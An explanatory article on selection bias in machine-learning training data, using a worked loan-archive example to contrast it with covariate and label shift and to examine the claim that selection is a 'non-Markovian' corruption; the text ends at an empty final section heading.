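# Selection bias in training data: in what sense it is a non-Markovian corruption, and why covariate-shift corrections fail on it

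## What is selection bias in a training dataset?

Selection bias is a mismatch between a dataset and the population it is meant to represent. It arises when an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on its outcome, or on unrecorded factors tied to the outcome. In machine learning the dataset is usually a training set, a collection of past cases with known features and outcomes, from which a program learns to predict the outcomes of new cases. Most learning methods assume that the past cases are a random draw from the same population as the new ones, but often they are not. Matthias Hein gives two examples in his chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A questionnaire about income underrepresents the rich, because rich people are less likely to answer it. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan has repayment histories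 only for the applicants it approved. Hein argues that even the most careful choice of training set would not have prevented the bias in such cases.

Statisticians and economists studied selection bias long before machine learning researchers did. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection bias as a specification error in regression, proposed a simple correction, and applied it to women's labor supply. Wages are observed only for women who work, and the pay a woman expects affects whether she takes a job, so observed wages are not a random sample of what women could earn (Winship and Mare, 1992, *Models for Sample Selection Bias*). Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated the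 problem in machine-learning terms.

### The selection formula

Let X be the inputs, meaning the recorded features of a case, and Y its outcome, with x and y for particular values. The target distribution, P, is the distribution of X and Y in the population where people will use the model. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input, which predictive models are usually trained to estimate. The training distribution, P̃, is the distribution of X and Y among the examples that entered the dataset. The selection indicator, S, is 1 if an example entered the dataset and 0 if it did not. The selection probability, s(x,y), is the probability that an example with input x and outcome y enters the dataset.

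The relation between P and P̃ takes two steps. Draw a case at random from the population: the chance that it has input x and outcome y, and also enters the dataset, is s(x,y)P(x,y). Adding this product over all inputs and outcomes gives P(S=1), the overall selected share. The training distribution describes only the cases that entered, so Bayes' rule divides the product by that share:

P̃(x,y) = s(x,y) P(x,y) / P(S=1)

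The selection weight, α(x,y) = s(x,y)/P(S=1), is the factor that multiplies P. The dataset has too many examples where α is above 1 and too few where it is below 1.

The letter α comes from *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023), which defines selection bias by the existence of such a factor and requires it to be bounded. In the formula, s(x,y) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so α cannot exceed 1/P(S=1). Conversely, Hein shows that if the ratio of training to target probabilities has a finite upper limit, some selection process could have produced the training distribution from the target distribution. Two normal distributions with the same variance but different means fail this condition, because their ratio grows without limit in one tail. A training distribution also fails if it contains kinds of example that the target population lacks,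 since selection can only remove examples.

### The loan archive

Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans to borrowers in group A and 1,000 to borrowers in group B, and someone later trains a model on the surviving records. The input X is the borrower's group, and the outcome Y is repayment or default. Records of repaid loans survive with probability 0.8 in both groups. Records of defaulted loans survive with probability 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

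| Group | True defaults | True default rate | Repaid loans in archive | Defaulted loans in archive | Default rate in archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 640 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 5.9% (40 of 680) |
| B | 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 320 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 36% (180 of 500) |

The archive holds 1,180 of the 2,000 loans, so P(S=1) is 0.59. The selection weight is 0.8/0.59, or about 1.36, for repaid loans, about 0.34 for defaults in A, and about 0.51 for defaults in B. Defaulted loans in A make up 10% of the population, and 0.10 × 0.34 gives 3.4%, which matches 40 loans out of 1,180. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* gives the formula without dividing by P(S=1), which would make the products for the four kinds of loan add up to 0.59 instead of 1.

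Within a single group the same reasoning gives the default rate that a model would learn:

P̃(y|x) = s(x,y) P(y|x) / P(S=1|x)

The default rate in the archive is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.68, or 5.9%, for group A and 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 36%, for group B. A model that fitted the archive perfectly would be badly wrong about both groups, and an archive ten times as large, with the same survival probabilities, would give the same wrong rates with more confidence. The archive also understates the default rate by a larger factor for A than for B. Borrowers in B truly default three times as often as borrowers in A, but in the archive they default about six times as often.

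We also cannot tell from the proportions in the archive how many records are missing, because multiplying every selection probability by the same number leaves α unchanged. For example, the mix of surviving records would have been the same if the lender had kept every repaid record, a quarter of the defaults in A, and three eighths of the defaults in B.

### Ignorable and non-ignorable selection

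Statisticians usually sort missing data into three classes, which they credit to Rubin. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing, as the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* puts it. They are missing at random if that probability may depend on recorded values but, given those, does not depend on the missing values. They are not missing at random if it depends on the missing values even given the recorded ones. This three-class scheme came after Rubin's 1976 paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the paper never mentions "missing completely at random" and instead has a separate notion, data "observed at random". They also found that some later authors required "missing at random" to hold only for the pattern of missing values that occurred, while most required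 it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. A selection probability s(x,y) describes selection for all possible cases, so it fits the broader sense.

The loan archive could have lost records in any of the three ways. If every record had survived with probability 0.59, the records would be missing completely at random, and the archive would hold about 590 loans from each group, with default rates of 20% and 60%. If records had survived with probability 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, whatever the outcome, the outcomes would be missing at random. The archive would then hold 680 loans from A with 136 defaults and 500 from B with 300 defaults, which gives the same default rates. The actual archive also has 680 and 500 loans, so group counts can't distinguish it from the second case, but it has only 40 and 180 defaults.

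Selection is ignorable if S is independent of Y given the recorded inputs, so that s(x,y) is the same for every y at a given x. The selection probability then cancels from the formula for P̃(y|x), leaving P(y|x). Selection is ignorable in the first two archives but non-ignorable in the actual one, where it still depends on the outcome within each group. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) calls this both "non-ignorable nonresponse" and "selection based on unobservables". To ignore the selection process in likelihood and Bayesian analysis, Rubin also requires that the parameters of the missing-data process be distinct from those of the data.

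Ignorable selection can still distort quantities that depend on the mix of inputs. The archive with 136 and 300 defaults has the right default rate in each group, but its pooled rate is 37% instead of the population's 40% because loans from A are overrepresented.

### Missing labels and missing examples

Rubin's scheme was developed for tables in which a row is present but one of its cells is blank. A training set can lack an outcome in this way, or it can lack the whole row. Winship and Mare illustrate the difference with a study of how education affects income. If the sample includes only people who earn less than $15,000, it is truncated, and the researcher knows nothing about the rest. If the sample also includes higher earners and records their education, but shows only that they earn $15,000 or more, it is censored. Ordinary regression gives biased estimates in both cases. In the truncated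 sample, the income limit excludes a larger share of well-educated people than of poorly educated people, so education appears to raise income less than it does.

A bank that keeps the application forms of people it turned down is missing only their labels. Machine-learning researchers call these selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats them as a special case of missing data, missing at random as long as selection depends only on what is observed. The loan archive is missing entire records, including which group each lost loan belonged to. It contains 680 loans from A and 500 from B, with no trace of the other 820. If only the labels were missing, someone using the archive could count 1,000 loans in each group and work out that 68% of A's outcomes and 50% of B's had survived.

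When whole records are lost and their survival depends only on the group, the process does not strictly meet Rubin's condition for "missing at random", because the group is missing from the lost records too. The default rate within each group is still correct. Defining ignorable selection as the independence of S and Y given X avoids this problem, because the definition covers both lost labels and lost records.

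### Unrecorded causes of selection

Selection can depend on the outcome even if nobody looks at it. Suppose the lender's careful branches vetted their borrowers and looked after their files, 90% of which survive, while its careless branches did neither, and 10% of their files survive. Survival depends only on the branch, and the archive does not record which branch made each loan.

Let careful branches have made 725 of the loans in A, with 25 defaults, and 500 of those in B, with 150 defaults. Careless branches made the remaining 275 and 500 loans, with 175 and 450 defaults. Of the 800 repaid loans in A, 700 came from careful branches and 100 from careless ones, so 630 + 10 = 640 records survive, or 80%. Of the 200 defaults in A, only 25 came from careful branches, and on average 22.5 + 17.5 = 40 records survive, or 20%. The same sum for B gives 80% and 30%. These are exactly the survival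 probabilities of the loan archive. In general, if U is the unrecorded factor and selection depends only on X and U, then

s(x,y) = Σᵤ P(u|x,y) P(S=1|x,u)

and this varies with y whenever the outcome carries information about U that bears on selection. A defaulted loan probably came from a careless branch, and careless branches lose files.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) uses U for the variables that cause selection and assumes that selection, S, is independent of the inputs and outcome given U. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) describes selection as non-random when unobserved factors affect both the outcome and the chance of selection, even given the observed covariates. The econometric model that Winship and Mare review has one equation for the outcome and another for selection.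 Each equation has an error term for whatever its variables don't capture, and a correlation between the two error terms produces the bias.

Whether selection is ignorable therefore depends on which inputs are recorded and how records go missing. If the archive listed the branch, X would consist of group and branch, and selection would be independent of default given X. The default rate among surviving files from careful branches in A would then match the true rate for those branches, 3.4%.

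### Zadrozny's four cases

Zadrozny models each example as a triple of input, outcome and selection indicator S, and the learner sees only examples with S = 1. She sets out four cases and, in a footnote, matches three of them to the missing-data classes.

| Case | Condition | Missing-data class in Zadrozny's footnote | Survival of loan records that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S independent of X and Y | Completely at random | 0.59 for every loan |
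| 2 | S independent of Y given X | At random | 0.68 in A, 0.50 in B |
| 3 | S independent of X given Y | No match offered | 0.8 if repaid, 0.2 if defaulted |
| 4 | No independence | Not at random | 0.8 if repaid; if defaulted, 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B |

The footnote does not classify case 3, selection on the outcome alone, but it is non-ignorable by the definitions above. Zadrozny sets it aside as a change in how common each label is, for which correction methods already existed. The loan archive falls under case 4, where she writes that the learner "cannot hope" to recover the mapping from features to labels without extra variables that control selection and are known for all examples, including the unselected ones. In the branch example, this would require a record of the branch for each of the 2,000 loans. She notes that econometricians usually assume case 4.

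Her method assumes case 2. She argues that this case matters most in practice because someone building a classifier cares about prediction and is free to add inputs. For example, a model that predicts a treatment's side effects should include whatever doctors use to decide whom to treat, even if it has no direct effect on the side effects. She concedes that the condition may fail because some of those variables are unavailable or because selection depends on the outcome, but she defends it as more realistic than assuming no bias. This is a fair reason to prefer case 2 to case 1, but it doesn't help someone working with the loan archive.

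For the rest of her paper, Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" to mean case 2 only, and some machine learning work still uses the term that way. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define the bias by the probability of selection given the input, without mentioning the outcome. Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, instead calls selection a bias only when it depends on the outcome, and otherwise treats it as a shift in the inputs. (He also wrongly describes Zadrozny's paper as being about selection on the label alone.) His usage agrees with that of Winship and Mare, for whom selection occurs when outcomes are missing nonrandomly given the inputs. A method advertised as a correction for sample selection bias may therefore assume that selection does not depend on the outcome, even though it did in the loan archive.

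## How does selection bias differ from covariate shift and label shift?

Covariate shift and label shift are two ways a training distribution can differ from a target distribution. Selection is a process that can cause either kind of shift, or a difference that fits neither, depending on whether the selection probability s(x,y) varies with the input, the outcome or both.

### What each shift holds fixed

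A joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Covariate shift changes P(x) but does not change P(y|x). For example, a lender may attract more borrowers from group A than it used to, while each group still defaults at its old rate. Label shift, also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", changes P(y) but does not change P(x|y). For example, an epidemic may make a disease more common, while the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.

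Usage has been less tidy than this. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one under which P(y|x) does change, the opposite of the usual meaning. Their own definitions are the two given here, with a causal condition added. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the outcome, as a customer's behavior determines whether there is credit card fraud. Label shift is for problems where the outcome determines the inputs, as a disease determines symptoms. (The summary at the end of their paper misprints label shift as a change that keeps P(y|x) fixed.)

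Knowing the causal direction may help in choosing whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. People who deploy a model can usually see the inputs of new cases but not their outcomes, and Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that they then can't know in advance which shift has occurred. The choice matters because models fitted under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously.

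That advice is sensible when the population itself has changed, but it can mislead when the shift comes from selection. Suppose a hospital keeps the file of every patient with a fever and throws away half of the others at random. Disease causes fever, so the causal rule would classify this as label shift. But the hospital selected on fever, which is the input, so the probability of disease given fever status is the same in the remaining files as in the full set. This makes it covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) defines both shifts without any causal condition, which is the more useful convention here.

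Authors disagree about where selection belongs in this scheme. Storkey's chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues lists sample selection bias as one kind of dataset shift (any difference between the training and target distributions), alongside covariate shift and label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues object that selection can cause a shift but is not one itself. They group it with changes over time or between places, which can also make training data unrepresentative. Their classification is clearer because it lets us ask which selection rules cause which shifts.

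### Selection on inputs, on outcomes, and on both

Selection that depends on the input only, with probability s(x), is ignorable, so s(x) cancels from P̃(y|x) and leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Only the mix of inputs moves:

P̃(x) = s(x) P(x) / P(S=1)

This is covariate shift, unless s(x) is constant, in which case nothing shifts. Zadrozny and Hein observed that ignorable selection produces covariate shift, and Tasche proved the converse in 2022, that selection produces covariate shift only if it is independent of the outcome given the inputs.

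When selection depends on the outcome only, with probability s(y), the same cancellation happens on the other side:

P̃(x|y) = s(y) P(x|y) / s(y) = P(x|y)

P̃(y) = s(y) P(y) / P(S=1)

Selection that depends only on the outcome produces label shift. Suppose instead that the selection probability s(x,y) varies with the outcome y at some input x, and with the input at some outcome. If every combination of input and outcome occurs in the population, the result is neither covariate shift nor label shift, because s(x,y) doesn't cancel out of P(y|x) or P(x|y).

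The table applies each rule to the 2,000 loans. The first row describes the full population, and the last is the loan archive.

| Survival of records | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | A's share of defaulted loans | A's share of repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All survive | 20% | 60% | 25% | 66.7% |
| By group: 0.68 in A, 0.50 in B | 20% | 60% | 31.2% | 73.1% |
| By outcome: 0.8 if repaid, 0.2 if defaulted | 5.9% | 27.3% | 25% | 66.7% |
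| By both: 0.8 if repaid; if defaulted, 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B | 5.9% | 36% | 18.2% | 66.7% |

Covariate shift requires the two default rates to match the first row, and label shift requires the two shares to match it. The loan archive meets neither requirement. Its default rates are far lower than those in the first row, and A's share of defaulted loans has fallen from 200 in 800 to 40 in 220. A's share of repaid loans still matches only because repaid records survive equally often in both groups.

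Moreno-Torres and colleagues sort selection rules in much the same way, but they write that selection not at random can introduce covariate shift, label shift or "concept shift", a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. By Tasche's result, selection that depends on the outcome at a given input cannot produce covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' statement is true only because they define "not at random" as making no independence assumption, so independence may still hold. The loan archive doesn't fit concept shift either, because P(x) has changed along with the default rates within the groups, with A's share of all loans rising from 50% to 57.6%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention shifts in both P(x) and P(y|x) for completeness, but write that these are so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve".

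Selection on inputs always gives covariate shift or no shift, but covariate shift can have other causes. For example, the training data may contain kinds of input that the target population lacks, which selection can't add.

### The odds identity

For an outcome with two values, one equation covers all these cases. Let Y = 1 stand for default and Y = 0 for repayment. Dividing the formula for P̃(1|x) by the one for P̃(0|x) removes the selected share at x, and rearranging gives the true odds of default:

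P(1|x) / P(0|x) = [P̃(1|x) / P̃(0|x)] × [s(x,0) / s(x,1)]

The true odds of default are the observed odds times the selection probability for repaid loans divided by that for defaulted loans. In group A, the archive has 40 defaults and 640 repaid loans, so the observed odds are 1 to 16. The correction factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the true odds are 1 to 4, or a default rate of 20%. In group B, the observed odds are 180 to 320, or 0.5625, and the factor is 0.8/0.3, about 2.67. The true odds are therefore 1.5, or a default rate of 60%.

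The factor is 1 at every input under covariate shift and can be any positive constant under label shift. In the loan archive it is 4 in one group and 2.67 in the other, so the archive fits neither definition.

When survival depends on the outcome alone, it multiplies the odds of default in A and B by the same factor. That factor cancels out of the odds ratio, which is the odds in B divided by the odds in A, so the ratio keeps its population value of 1.5/0.25 = 6 even though both default rates are wrong. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, where they deliberately recruit sick people at a higher rate than healthy ones. In the loan archive, however, the odds ratio has risen to 9.

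However, the factor depends on selection probabilities that the archive does not contain. Hein gives an equivalent formula for recovering P(y|x), but Tasche calls it "of limited practical usefulness" because estimating the selection probability for each class requires the labels of the unselected examples.

### Selection as a common effect

In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each direct cause is an arrow. In the graph for the loan archive, an arrow runs from group to default, in the loose sense that the groups default at different rates. Arrows also run from both group and default into S, so selection is a common effect of the input and the outcome.

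Restricting the data to cases with S = 1 holds this common effect fixed, which generally creates an association between its causes even if there was none before. Suppose 40% of borrowers had defaulted in each group, so that group and default were unrelated. With the loan archive's survival probabilities, 600 repaid and 400 defaulted loans in A would leave 480 and 80 records, a default rate of 14.3%. The same loans in B would leave 480 and 120, a rate of 20%. Someone studying the archive would wrongly conclude that B was riskier.

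Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, describe another route that operates even when selection depends only on the outcome. The outcome is a common effect of the recorded inputs and unrecorded circumstances. Selecting on the outcome partly fixes it, which links the inputs to those circumstances. For example, borrowers in B who repay have probably had more luck, or more help from relatives, than borrowers in A who repay. An archive that favors repaid loans will therefore overrepresent lucky borrowers, and more so in B than in A.

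Selection bias differs from confounding, where an omitted variable causes both the input and the outcome. When the input is a treatment, researchers can remove confounding by assigning it at random, because the omitted variable then doesn't influence who gets it. Random assignment does not remove selection bias, because people can drop out of the data afterwards for reasons connected with the outcome.

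### When selected data are enough

Bareinboim and colleagues ask when P(y|x) can be recovered from selected data, given a causal graph that includes S. They call P(y|x) recoverable if any two models that fit the graph and give the same distribution of selected examples also give the same P(y|x). They prove that this holds if and only if the graph implies that S is independent of Y given X.

If selection is ignorable, P(y|x) can be recovered from the selected data because P̃(y|x) equals P(y|x). The converse is less obvious, as *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) remarks, because another calculation might recover P(y|x) even when P̃(y|x) differs from it. Bareinboim and colleagues rule this out by constructing pairs of models that agree on the selected data but disagree on P(y|x).

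Their smallest example has an arrow from X to Y and another from Y to S. In the first model, the two outcomes are equally likely at every input, and selection keeps them with probabilities α and β, so the first outcome's share of the selected examples is α/(α+β). In the second model, the first outcome's true probability is α/(α+β), and selection ignores the outcome. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the first outcome makes up 80% of the selected data in both models, although its true probability is 50% in the first and 80% in the second.

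The same construction works for the loan archive. Its records could have come from a population with default rates of 20% and 60%, or from one with rates of 5.9% and 36% that lost records at random. By the odds identity, a population with any pair of default rates strictly between 0 and 100% could have produced the same archive, given suitable survival probabilities.

The theorem's condition is the same independence that Tasche found to be necessary for covariate shift. So P(y|x) is recoverable from selected data alone only when selection has not distorted it. The theorem does not rule out recovery using outside data, known selection probabilities, or assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships, such as the linear equations and normally distributed errors in Heckman's correction. It also requires a causal graph, which Bareinboim and colleagues admit is demanding.

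The graph can reveal selection bias even when selection depends only on a variable that does not directly affect the outcome. Suppose a lender records the size of each loan but not the branch or the borrower's income. Some branches are more generous than others, and some are better at keeping files, so whether a loan's record survives depends on the branch. Income affects both the size of the loan and the chance of default, while the branch has no effect of its own on repayment. Among loans of the same size, however, the branch is informative about income, and so about default, because a large loan from a cautious branch suggests a high income, while a generous branch lends large sums to almost anyone. P(default | loan size) is therefore not recoverable from the surviving records. It would be if income had no effect on loan size.

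### When the best classifier survives

A model can have the wrong probabilities and still make the right decisions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best possible classifier predicts whichever outcome has a probability above 50%. For group A that is repayment, whether the default rate is the archive's 5.9% or the true 20%. For group B it is repayment at the archive's rate of 36%, but default at the true rate of 60%.

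Hein worked out when the two classifiers agree. Take repayment as the positive outcome, and define the observed margin as m(x) = 2P̃(repaid|x) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive where most of the observed loans were repaid. His selection index measures how far selection favors repaid loans:

i(x) = [s(x,repaid) − s(x,default)] / [s(x,repaid) + s(x,default)]

If both selection probabilities are above zero, the true margin is (m − i)/(1 − i·m), and the classifiers agree at x exactly when

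|m(x)| ≥ sign(m(x)) · i(x)

If selection favors the majority outcome among the selected examples, that outcome is the true majority only if its margin exceeds the index. If selection favors the minority outcome, the observed majority is always the true one. The margin exceeds the index in A (0.88 against 0.60) but not in B (0.28 against 0.45).

Hein also gives the extra error that disagreement causes, which is the size of the true margin averaged over the target population, with zero counted wherever the condition holds. The true margin in B is −0.2, and half of all borrowers are in B, so the extra error is 10 percentage points. A direct count gives the same result, since the best classifier misclassifies 30% of borrowers and the one learned from the archive, which predicts repayment for everybody, misclassifies 40%. On records from the archive, however, the second classifier would misclassify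 only 220 of 1,180 loans, or 18.6%.

Someone who knew the survival probabilities could correct the decisions by moving the threshold. Hein's corrected rule predicts repayment only where the observed repayment rate exceeds s(x,repaid) / [s(x,repaid) + s(x,default)]. That threshold is 80% in A, where the observed rate is 94.1%, and 72.7% in B, where it is 64%, so the rule correctly predicts repayment in A and default in B. But the training data alone contain no information about these probabilities, as Hein says.

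How reassuring group A's figures are depends on how the lender uses them. A lender that rejected anyone with more than a 10% chance of default would accept A's borrowers based on the archive's figures but reject them based on the true ones. A lender that used the archive's default rates to set interest rates would charge both groups too little.

### Shifts in inputs and outcomes together

Researchers have defined broader classes of shift for cases that are neither covariate shift nor label shift. Each class allows more to change than those two do but still holds something fixed, so it covers some selection rules and not others.

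Factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021, assumes that the ratio between the two distributions is a function of the input times a function of the outcome. Covariate shift and label shift are the special cases in which one of these functions is constant. Tasche shows in a 2026 paper that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse, and credits the observation to Dong and colleagues.

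For selection, the assumption means that s(x,y) = u(x)v(y). This would be reasonable if a lender lost some files in a fire at one group's records office and separately purged a fixed share of defaulted accounts. With two outcomes, the correction factor becomes v(0)/v(1), which is the same at every input. The loan archive doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its factors are 4 and 2.67. A constant factor also preserves the ranking of inputs by risk, whereas selection in general can change that ranking. If only 2% of B's defaulted records had survived, B's default rate in the archive would have been 12 in 332, or 3.6%, and B would have looked safer than A.

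In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche mainly warns that unlabeled data from the target population do not identify a factorizable joint shift, although they can identify a covariate shift or a label shift. In the loan archive, suppose we learn that the two groups are equally large in the population. We can multiply the odds of default in both groups by any common factor, then reweight the groups to equal size, and the result will be a factorizable joint shift. A factor of 1 gives covariate shift, with default rates of 5.9% and 36%. A factor of 16/7 gives label shift, with rates of 12.5% and 56.3%.

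Knowing the overall default rate as well would determine the factor, because Tasche proves that for two outcomes it is then unique as long as inputs and outcomes are related. In the loan archive, an overall rate of 40% gives a factor of about 3.12 and default rates of 16.3% in A and 63.7% in B. These are closer to the true 20% and 60%, but still wrong because the assumption is false. Tasche suggests checking that none of the implied selection probabilities exceeds 1. Here they are about 0.76 and 0.25 in A, and 0.88 and 0.28 in B, so the check does not reveal the error.

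Sparse joint shift handles the loan archive's kind of selection better, but it needs more features than the archive records. It splits the inputs into a few features Z and the remaining features W. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) states the assumption that the joint distribution of Z and the outcome may change in any way, while P(w|y,z) stays fixed. Selection satisfies this if it depends only on Z and the outcome, since s(z,y) then cancels from P(w|y,z), just as s(y) did under label shift. The loan archive qualifies with Z as the group, but the group is its only input, so there is no W and the assumption places no constraint on how the data distribution changes.

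Suppose the archive also recorded whether each borrower had a savings account, and that in group B 70% of those who repaid had one, against 40% of those who defaulted. If savings have no effect on survival beyond group and outcome, both percentages are the same in the archive as in the population. Now suppose a survey finds that 52% of all borrowers in B have savings accounts. If d is B's true default rate, then

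0.4d + 0.7(1 − d) = 0.52

and d is 60%, which is correct. We never had to observe the outcome of a lost loan. The probability for an individual borrower then follows from a correction formula that Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove, and that *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) had already stated in a different formalism. In the notation used here, it is

P(y|w,z) ∝ P̃(y|w,z) · P(y|z) / P̃(y|z)

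where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. For a borrower in B with savings, the archive gives a default probability of 24.3%, and the formula raises it to 46.2%. All this depends on savings having no separate effect on which records survive. If savers' files were better kept, the percentages in the archive would be off, and so would d.

Conditional probability shift, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's own refinement, keeps the assumption about P(w|y,z) but requires P(y|z) to change. This excludes the case where only the distribution of Z changes, which they consider of little interest because P(y|w,z) is then the same in both distributions and a classifier needs no correction. They also drop the expectation that Z contains only a few features. They model P(y|z) in the target population with a multinomial regression, which they fit by alternating between estimating the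 missing outcomes and updating the model.

Label-shift methods can miss changes within groups that cancel out overall. In one of their examples, a disease affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the training population, but 10% and 50% in the target population. If the age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so a method that corrects only for a change in the overall rate would make no correction. In experiments on synthetic data and on MIMIC, a database of medical records, their method classified target cases more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the overall rate stayed the same and the rates within groups changed.

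## In what sense is selection a non-Markovian corruption?

Iacovissi and colleagues classify selection bias as a "non-Markovian" corruption of data. The term concerns whether a mathematical object called a Markov kernel can describe the change from the target distribution P to the training distribution P̃. It does not refer to memory over time, as it usually does in the study of random processes, where the next state of a non-Markovian process depends on its history as well as on its present state.

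### Markov kernels

A Markov kernel maps each point to a probability distribution over points, so it preserves total probability. For example, if a clerk records 20% of defaulted loans as repaid and records all repaid loans correctly, the kernel is a table of four probabilities.

| | Truly repaid | Truly defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaid | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recorded as defaulted | 0 | 0.8 |

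Each column adds up to 1 because the clerk records every loan as one thing or the other. If κ(z,z′) is the probability that the kernel turns point z into point z′, the new distribution is

P̃(z′) = Σ_z P(z) κ(z,z′)

In group B, where 600 of 1,000 loans defaulted, the clerk's books show 480 defaults and 520 repaid loans. In group A, they show 160 defaults and 840 repaid loans. The books are wrong, but they still contain all 2,000 loans. The table doesn't include the default rate, so someone could fill it in by watching the clerk and then apply it to any lender's loans.

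A kernel can also act differently on different inputs. Iacovissi and colleagues give an example in which the true outcome is whether a person reoffends, but the dataset records only whether police rearrest them. They assume that police miss 1 in 10 Black reoffenders and 1 in 5 white ones, and never rearrest anyone who did not reoffend. If half of each group reoffends, the recorded rates are 45% for the Black group and 40% for the white group. If 60% of the Black group reoffends instead, the same kernel gives a recorded rate of 54% for that group.

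### The classification of corruptions

In this framework, a learning problem consists of a loss function (the penalty for each wrong prediction), a model class (the set of models the learner may choose from), and a data distribution P. A general corruption is any change to any of the three, such as replacing the loss function with a more convenient one. A Markovian corruption changes only the distribution, by applying a Markov kernel to P.

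Iacovissi and colleagues classify Markovian corruptions by which variables the kernel depends on and which it changes. The clerk's kernel depends on the outcome and changes the outcome, so it is a "simple" corruption. The rearrest kernel depends on both the input and the outcome but changes only the outcome, so they call it "2-dependent". The type affects what a repair has to do. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that corrupting only the outcomes is equivalent, in terms of the best achievable average loss, to changing the loss function, whereas corrupting the inputs also affects the model class.

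They also prove that for every pair P and P̃, some Markov kernel links the two. Yet their table of known corruptions marks selection bias as non-Markovian, along with mutually contaminated distributions, in which each observed class is a mixture of the true ones. *A Theory of Data Corruption*, a short summary of the same project, presents both as famous examples not covered by Markovian corruption. These statements seem to contradict each other, but whether they do depends on what we require of the kernel.

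### The argument from the selection weight

The definition of selection bias by a bounded selection weight α comes from Hein's chapter. The obvious kernel to try keeps each point z where it is and scales its mass by α(z). In the loan archive, this kernel would turn each repaid loan into 1.36 repaid loans, each default in A into 0.34 of a default, and each default in B into 0.51. A Markov kernel must give every starting point a total mass of exactly 1. The scaling kernel does so only if α is 1 everywhere, in which case there is no selection bias.

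This much is correct, but Iacovissi and colleagues then try to rule out every other Markov kernel. They write the kernel as a density k relative to P, so that κ(z,z′) = k(z,z′)P(z′). The new distribution is then P(z′)β(z′), where

β(z′) = Σ_z k(z,z′) P(z)

To reproduce the selection, β must equal α. The Markov condition is

Σ_z′ k(z,z′) P(z′) = 1 for every z

From this they infer that β, and therefore α, must be 1 everywhere. The inference is invalid because the Markov condition sums over destinations for a fixed starting point, while β sums over starting points for a fixed destination. In the clerk's table, the Markov condition applies to columns and β to rows.

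A counterexample is k(z,z′) = α(z′), which ignores the starting point and replaces every record with a fresh draw from P̃. In the loan archive, any loan would become a repaid loan in A with probability 54.2%, a default in A with 3.4%, a repaid loan in B with 27.1%, or a default in B with 15.3%. These probabilities add up to 100%, so the kernel is Markov, and it turns P into exactly P̃ even though α is far from 1. If β were 1 everywhere, the kernel would leave P unchanged, but most Markov kernels, including the clerk's, change P.

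Right after the proof, Iacovissi and colleagues call the existence of such a kernel obvious, but object that it would not reflect the "natural" definition of selection bias, which acts through the weight. So their argument can establish at most that no Markov kernel works by multiplying each point by α, which was already clear from the scaling kernel.

### The 2024 and 2026 versions

The 2026 version of the paper, which Iacovissi and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, keeps the proof from the 2024 version and adds a "Markovian definition" of selection bias. This definition chains two kernels using the selection indicator S. The first replaces each record with a value of S, regardless of the record's contents. The second replaces that value with a new record, drawn from the training distribution if S is 1. Like the counterexample above, the combined kernel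 is constant, meaning that it sends every point to the same distribution.

The construction is incomplete because it does not specify what happens when S is 0. If S were 1 with probability 0.59 and a 0 led to a draw from the lost records, the result would be the original 2,000 loans in their original proportions, not the archive. The chain produces P̃ only if S is always 1 or if both values of S lead to P̃.

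When S depends on the record through s(x,y), as it does in the selection formula, the definition by α and the definition by S allow exactly the same pairs of P and P̃. P̃ is then P conditional on S = 1, which always gives a bounded α, and by Hein's result any bounded α could have arisen in this way. Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that the definitions are not equivalent, and that researchers should combine them only after careful examination, because the output of a constant kernel doesn't depend on P and so may not have a density relative to P. That is true of their construction, but only because they made S independent of the data. The two definitions do differ in the mechanism they suggest, since one reweights records and the other replaces them.

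### One kernel for every population

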